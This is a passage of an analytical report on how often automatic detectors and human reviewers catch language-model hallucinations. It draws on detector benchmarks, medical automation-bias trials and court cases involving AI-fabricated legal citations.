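| Detector | Recall | Sound answers blocked | Wrong answers delivered | Sound answers withheld | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 10% | 20 | 90 | 2.4% |
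| o3-mini with marked summaries, FaithBench | 81% | 13% | 19 | 120 | 2.3% |
| Azure, Emery and colleagues' test | 80% | 22% | 20 | 201 | 2.8% |
| Google, Emery and colleagues' test | 92% | 45% | 8 | 409 | 1.7% |
| Azure, Shelf's test | 35% | 4% | 65 | 40 | 7.0% |

Google's check has the lowest residual error rate in the table, but it would withhold almost half of the sound answers. Azure's rate is more than twice as high in one test as in the other, so a bank can't treat either figure as the product's general error rate.

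The example's detector is also better than most. If the risk scores of sound and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of wrong answers while blocking 10% of sound ones corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93. Only the specially trained judge reached that level on RAGTruth. At an AUROC of 0.85, which is more typical of an untrained judge, catching 80% of wrong answers would mean blocking about 27% of sound ones.

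As with content filters, the trade-off gets worse when errors are rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 drafts were wrong, the detector in the example would cut the error rate from 2% to 0.5% but withhold about six correct answers for each error it caught.

### FlowX's case for "zero hallucination"

Răduță and colleagues at FlowX argue that companies should stop waiting for a model that never hallucinates. Any language model can produce unsupported text, and a judge that catches 95% of it still lets one bad answer in 20 through. Engineers in other fields assume that parts will fail and design the whole system to contain the failures. In their view, "zero hallucination" is "a property a system enforces" by stopping or flagging the model's errors before they do harm.

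FlowX's proposed system has six layers: approved source documents, limits on what the model can do, several independent checks, abstention when support is weak, complete logs and continuous monitoring. If the layers miss errors independently, the share that gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates. Matching is important in this design because it doesn't use a language model, so it shouldn't share a language-model judge's tendency to accept plausible errors.

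The argument for layers is sound, but the name is too strong because, according to the paper, some errors will still escape. Logs and monitoring help people investigate a wrong answer and prevent the next one, but they don't stop the original error from reaching a customer. In the paper's case study of an insurer, which uses invented figures, hallucinations fall from 28% to 8% after repairs.

FlowX also tested two of its checks on 2,700 RAGTruth answers, about 35% of which contained a hallucination. It used a simplified version of its matching software, not the commercial product.

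| Check | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.640 | 0.416 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge | 0.846 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as a judge | 0.843 | 0.694 |
| Matching averaged with Claude | 0.841 | 0.692 |
| Matching averaged with GPT | 0.837 | 0.705 |

Averaging in the weaker check made almost no difference. It slightly lowered AUROC and slightly raised average precision, which depends more on the answers with the highest risk scores. Răduță and colleagues suggest learning how much weight to give each check, or blocking an answer if either check flags it, but tested neither.

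Matching alone caught 84% of the hallucinated answers, but its precision of 41.5% implies that it also flagged about 64% of the sound ones. On text based on structured records, its AUROC was 0.667, only modestly above the 0.57 it achieved on summaries and answers to questions. The paper is too generous in calling matching a strong signal for text based on structured records. The F1 of 0.776 on these records is a poorer guide than the AUROC, because the reported figures imply that about 64% of those answers contained a hallucination, so flagging every one would have given an F1 of about 0.78.

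Matching could still be useful for a bank, because RAGTruth's answers are in sentences, while FlowX designed the method for forms with fields such as a policy number or an amount due. A test on a few thousand invoices would show whether it works on forms.

### When two detectors miss the same errors

Suppose the bank adds a second detector with the same 80% recall and 10% wrongful blocks, and withholds any answer that either detector flags. The benefit depends on how much the two detectors' mistakes overlap.

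| Second detector | Wrong answers delivered | Sound answers withheld | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 90 | 2.4% |
| Its misses and wrongful blocks are independent of the first's | 4 | 171 | 0.5% |
| It catches only 5 of the 20 misses; wrongful blocks are independent | 15 | 171 | 2.0% |
| It misses the same 20; wrongful blocks are independent | 20 | 171 | 2.7% |
| It makes exactly the same mistakes | 20 | 90 | 2.4% |

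If two detectors miss errors independently, adding the second cuts the residual error rate by more than three-quarters. If the second detector misses the same 20 errors as the first but blocks different sound answers, the rate rises, because customers get the same number of wrong answers and fewer sound ones.

Tamber and colleagues' results suggest that judges often make the same mistakes. Three models, each given the marked examples, voted on FaithBench summaries. Their individual balanced accuracies were 73.2%, 77.5% and 79.5%. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote should have reached roughly 86%, but it reached 80.7%, barely more than the best of the three. Adding o3-mini to the vote gave 80.2%, below the 84.0% that o3-mini reached alone.

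FlowX's results don't show whether matching and judging miss different hallucinations. The paper reports how well each check ranks the 2,700 answers overall, but not how many hallucinations both missed. The two judges have nearly identical scores, but they could still disagree on individual answers.

Detectors miss some of the same errors because they receive the same documents. If the chatbot quotes the bank's outdated rate sheet, all four kinds of detector would probably pass the answer, and a fifth that relied on the same sheet wouldn't help. The bank needs a check that uses other information, such as the live rate database.

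Before paying for a second detector, a bank can measure how many errors both detectors would miss. It could run both on 500 answers that it knows are wrong. If each misses 100 of them and the misses are independent, both should miss about 20 of the same answers. If both miss 75 instead, the second detector catches only a quarter of the errors that the first misses.

### Withholding the least supported answers

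A detector's score can also be used to decide how many answers to withhold. Răduță and colleagues ranked the RAGTruth answers by their matching score and simulated withholding the lowest-ranked ones. The last two columns are calculated from the percentages they reported.

| Share withheld | Share of delivered answers that were sound | Sound answers delivered, per 100 drafts | Hallucinated answers delivered, per 100 drafts |
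|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 65 | 35 |
| 20% | 67.4% | 54 | 26 |
| 50% | 76.0% | 38 | 12 |

Withholding half of the answers cut the hallucinated ones by about two-thirds, but it also removed 27 sound answers for every 23 hallucinated ones. A perfect detector would have withheld only the 35 hallucinated answers. This curve uses matching alone, and a judge's ranking would probably produce a better curve.

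Parchiev and colleagues achieved a better tradeoff between wrong answers removed and correct answers lost by using two checks at different stages. They tested a system that answers questions from its memory of long conversations. GPT-5.4-mini checked whether the retrieved text contained enough information before the model answered, and whether that text supported the answer afterward. Accuracy on delivered answers rose from 62.4% to 79.3%, and the system withheld 35.9% of its answers. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 38 to 13 and correct ones from 62 to 51.

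Each check alone withheld about 20% of the answers, so the two mostly stopped different ones, which makes sense because one tests for missing information in the source and the other for unsupported statements in the answer. Even so, a perfect detector could have reached 78% accuracy by withholding only 20% of the answers.

The downside of abstaining depends on what happens to the unanswered questions. If a bank received 10,000 questions a day and withheld half of the answers, its staff would have to handle 5,000 questions. At FlowX's measured rates, the model would already have answered about 2,700 of those correctly.

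## How many remaining errors human reviewers catch

Answers that pass the automatic checks often go to a doctor, lawyer or analyst, who is responsible under the rules for any remaining errors. In the bank example, the detector let through 20 wrong answers among 830. A reviewer who caught half of them would leave 10, and one who caught a tenth would leave 18. The clearest measurements of the share of errors reviewers catch come from medicine, where researchers have shown doctors wrong advice and recorded how they responded.

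### Doctors who received planted errors

In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other doctors graded the reasoning without knowing who was in which group.

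*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors scored an average of 84.9% with unaltered AI advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect, because the group given flawed advice received sound advice in half of its cases. If it did as well as the other group on those cases, its first-choice diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. That figure also includes doctors who never read the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so doctors who read the flawed advice probably caught the errors less than 62% of the time.

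The trial had no group that worked without AI, so the gap it found combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that comes closer to separating these effects. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below their baseline.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

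Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. Each doctor first recorded an answer alone. The software then displayed an answer from CORA, a retrieval system running on the open model Llama 4 Scout, along with the passages it cited. The doctor judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The researchers did not plant errors in CORA's answers, so any mistakes were ones the system had made.

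The published counts are detailed enough to work out how the doctors did when CORA was right and when it was wrong:

| | Decisions | Doctor right before seeing CORA's answer | Doctor right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

The doctors correctly answered about a third of the questions that CORA got wrong, and they would have done better on those questions without it. Their overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6% because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong.

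Accepting all of CORA's answers would have scored 87.5%. When doctors reviewed the answers, they corrected 31 wrong ones but ended with a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right. This is weak evidence for removing doctors from the process, because in a multiple-choice test they know nothing about the patient that the software doesn't, while on a ward they can examine the patient.

The doctors caught far more of CORA's errors when they judged that none of its citations supported its answer. In 48 decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where no citation seemed supportive, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

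These are small numbers, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the questions with misleadingly relevant sources may simply have been harder. Even so, the result casts doubt on the case for grounding, which depends on a person comparing the answer with its source. These doctors did compare them, and a passage about the right disease or drug often persuaded them anyway. The study also made them commit to an answer first and then rate every passage, steps that a doctor signing discharge summaries at the end of a shift may skip.

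Other studies are more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested an image model, not a language model, with pathologists. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Pathologists read slides every day, so they may find it easier to reject a wrong label than a wrong answer to a question about a rare disease.

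*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether doctors in real consultations copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from other doctors' notes. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors they noticed.

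### Whether correct answers make people check less

Many people assume that reviewers relax after a long run of correct answers. The closest test of this is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

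| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. The experiment shows strong automation bias, but it does not show that the ten correct suggestions at the start caused it. The review describes no group that went without them, so the wrong suggestions might have misled the radiologists just as badly on the first image.

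There is better evidence that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify, from research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. If reviewers do the same, they are probably worst at catching omissions, which take the longest to check.

If trust does build up with correct answers, these experiments probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch in ordinary work. The advice was wrong in half of the cases for the misled group in Pakistan, 30% of the later mammograms and 12.5% of the dermatology decisions. In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, doctors found a potentially serious error in only 5.3% of draft notes. A better model would make errors rarer still, so reviewers might miss a larger share of them. The number of errors left after review would still fall, but perhaps by less than the drop in the model's error rate suggests.

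### What courts have found in lawyers' filings

All of these experiments tested health professionals. For lawyers, court decisions offer a different kind of evidence, because each one describes a filing that somebody should have checked. Banks have no similar public record, because no court publishes an opinion when a credit analyst overlooks a wrong figure in an internal memo.

In the best-known decision, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was. According to Hicks, appeals courts have started quoting the judge's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

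Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, began compiling such decisions, including earlier ones, in April 2025. His database held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags court documents. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

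Charlotin normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on material a model had made up. An accusation from the other side isn't enough, though he uses his own judgement to include some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Each entry lists who filed the document, the tool, the type of error and any penalty, but many give the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified".

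Most of the filers had no lawyer. Hicks counts more than 800 cases involving licensed lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in June about 60% of filers were self-represented and 40% were lawyers. In Britain, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) provisionally classifies 64 of 100 entries as self-represented, 18 as lawyers, and the rest as mixed or unclear.

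AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the tools used were most often mainstream chatbots, especially ChatGPT. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Only 34 of the decisions named a tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's tools in six and LexisNexis's in three. About 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers.

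These counts are not a sound basis for ranking the tools, because more people use ChatGPT and courts often learn which tool a lawyer used only when the lawyer admits it. The figure for small firms is also hard to interpret, because small practices make up much of the American legal profession. Part of the explanation may be that solo lawyers have no colleague to read their drafts.

### Six hours of work on a Westlaw draft

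The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) involved a specialist legal tool, Westlaw's CoCounsel. A court-appointed lawyer was appealing a client's sentence in a drug case. A member of his staff uploaded the trial documents to CoCounsel, which drafted the brief. The lawyer then spent six hours adding to the draft. He had practised for 40 years without facing discipline.

Every authority at issue was real, but three quotations didn't appear in the cited sources. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a sentencing increase in an earlier case, *Washington*, when the court had upheld it. For another case, *Anthony*, the brief quoted the court as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, but the defendant had conceded his role as a director and supervisor.

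The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They removed the lawyer from the appeal, denied him payment for it and referred him for possible discipline. The lawyer admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he hadn't adequately verified the draft.

At 15 minutes per case, six hours would have been enough to check 24 cases. Time spent on a draft is therefore a poor measure of how well a professional has checked it, since she may have spent that time improving the argument. A hospital that records how long doctors keep a summary open would have the same problem.

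### Why the count is not an error rate

Charlotin's database contains only errors that the person filing missed and a court then noticed, so it leaves out invented cases that lawyers caught before filing and those that judges also missed.

The number of filings written with AI is also unknown. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, divides about 955 American incidents by roughly 40 million cases filed since 2023 to get a rate of about 0.002%. Clio warns that the count includes only hallucinations that someone caught. The denominator is a bigger problem because it includes every case in which nobody used AI. If 1% of the cases involved an AI-assisted filing and courts noticed a tenth of the hallucinations, the rate among AI-assisted cases would be about 2.4%, a thousand times higher. Both assumptions are invented, but nothing in the database rules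 them out.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Langham (2026) gives US totals of 37 incidents in 2024 and 524 in 2025. More lawyers and litigants were using AI, and courts had learned to look for its mistakes, so the 14-fold increase can't be due to carelessness alone. The decisions have also become easier to find. UNC Law Library reports that the main legal research platforms now put warnings on decisions that cite hallucinated authorities.

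More recently, the count has fallen. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, which is plausible, although the latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions. The errors may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law.

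Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who may not know that a citation needs checking or may have no access to a legal database. Only the 800 or so cases involving lawyers are evidence of whether professionals catch errors. These cases show that professional review can fail completely, but not how often it does.

Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". He has developed a product that checks references for hallucinations, so he has more to gain from saying that there are many.

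### Warnings, marked summaries and second readers

A warning next to a doubtful answer seems to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and the average of ratings from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

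That is about half of the damage that planted errors did in the 2025 trial, which is encouraging even though the two trials used different models. The trial doesn't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light produced the improvement. The traffic light may also do worse outside the experiment, because models seem to detect planted errors more easily than errors other models make on their own. A green light on a wrong answer could then mislead a doctor, just as a citation that appears to support the answer could.

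Lawyers have a harder job with depositions, which are transcripts of sworn pretrial testimony that often run to hundreds of pages. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype that helps a lawyer review a summary. A language model extracts a list of facts from the transcript, each with its page and line numbers. A model then marks each fact as present, partly present or missing in the summary, and checks whether the summary's citations support its statements. Clicking on a citation opens the exact passage.

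In one example, the summary says that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited testimony mentions the $10 million but not life insurance, so the prototype marks the citation as insufficient. Near matches like this misled the dermatologists. The lawyer can also compare two summaries side by side to see which facts appear in only one of them, or in neither. The software suggests changes but leaves every edit to the lawyer.

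Farzi and colleagues demonstrate the design on nine depositions but report no test with lawyers, so it isn't known how many more errors a lawyer would catch with it. The list of missing facts is the most promising part, because lawyers can't find omissions by clicking on the statements that are there. It is also the part most likely to reassure them falsely, since a similar method that Fox and colleagues used on medical notes flagged only about a quarter of the notes that had an omission. Farzi and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Norkute and colleagues in which highlighting the source text raised legal experts' trust and cut their editing time. Neither trust nor editing time measures how many errors the experts caught, and more trust with less editing could even mean that they caught fewer.

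Citation checkers are more reliable because their task is narrow. They would have caught the invented cases in *Mata* but none of the errors in *Farris*. Users also need to know how each checker works. The Free Law Project's lookup page, according to Hicks, checks only the first citation in any text pasted into it, so a lawyer who pastes in a whole brief has checked only one citation. Checking every citation at once requires the project's programming interface.

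A second reader should also help if she checks the work. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer prepared an outline using CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, then sent it to colleagues without telling them that he had used AI. The false citations passed through two law firms and into a brief. The ABA Journal reports that when the court-appointed official who read the brief queried two errors, an associate assured him that the citations had been "addressed and updated". He learned only after demanding a formal explanation that AI had produced them. Each colleague may have assumed that an earlier one had checked the sources.

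Opposing lawyers have a strong motive to find false citations, but even they miss some. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations. The ABA Journal reports that the court found the appeal frivolous but refused to award legal fees to the other side. The other side's lawyers hadn't told the court about the fabrications, and seem to have learned of them only when the court raised the issue.
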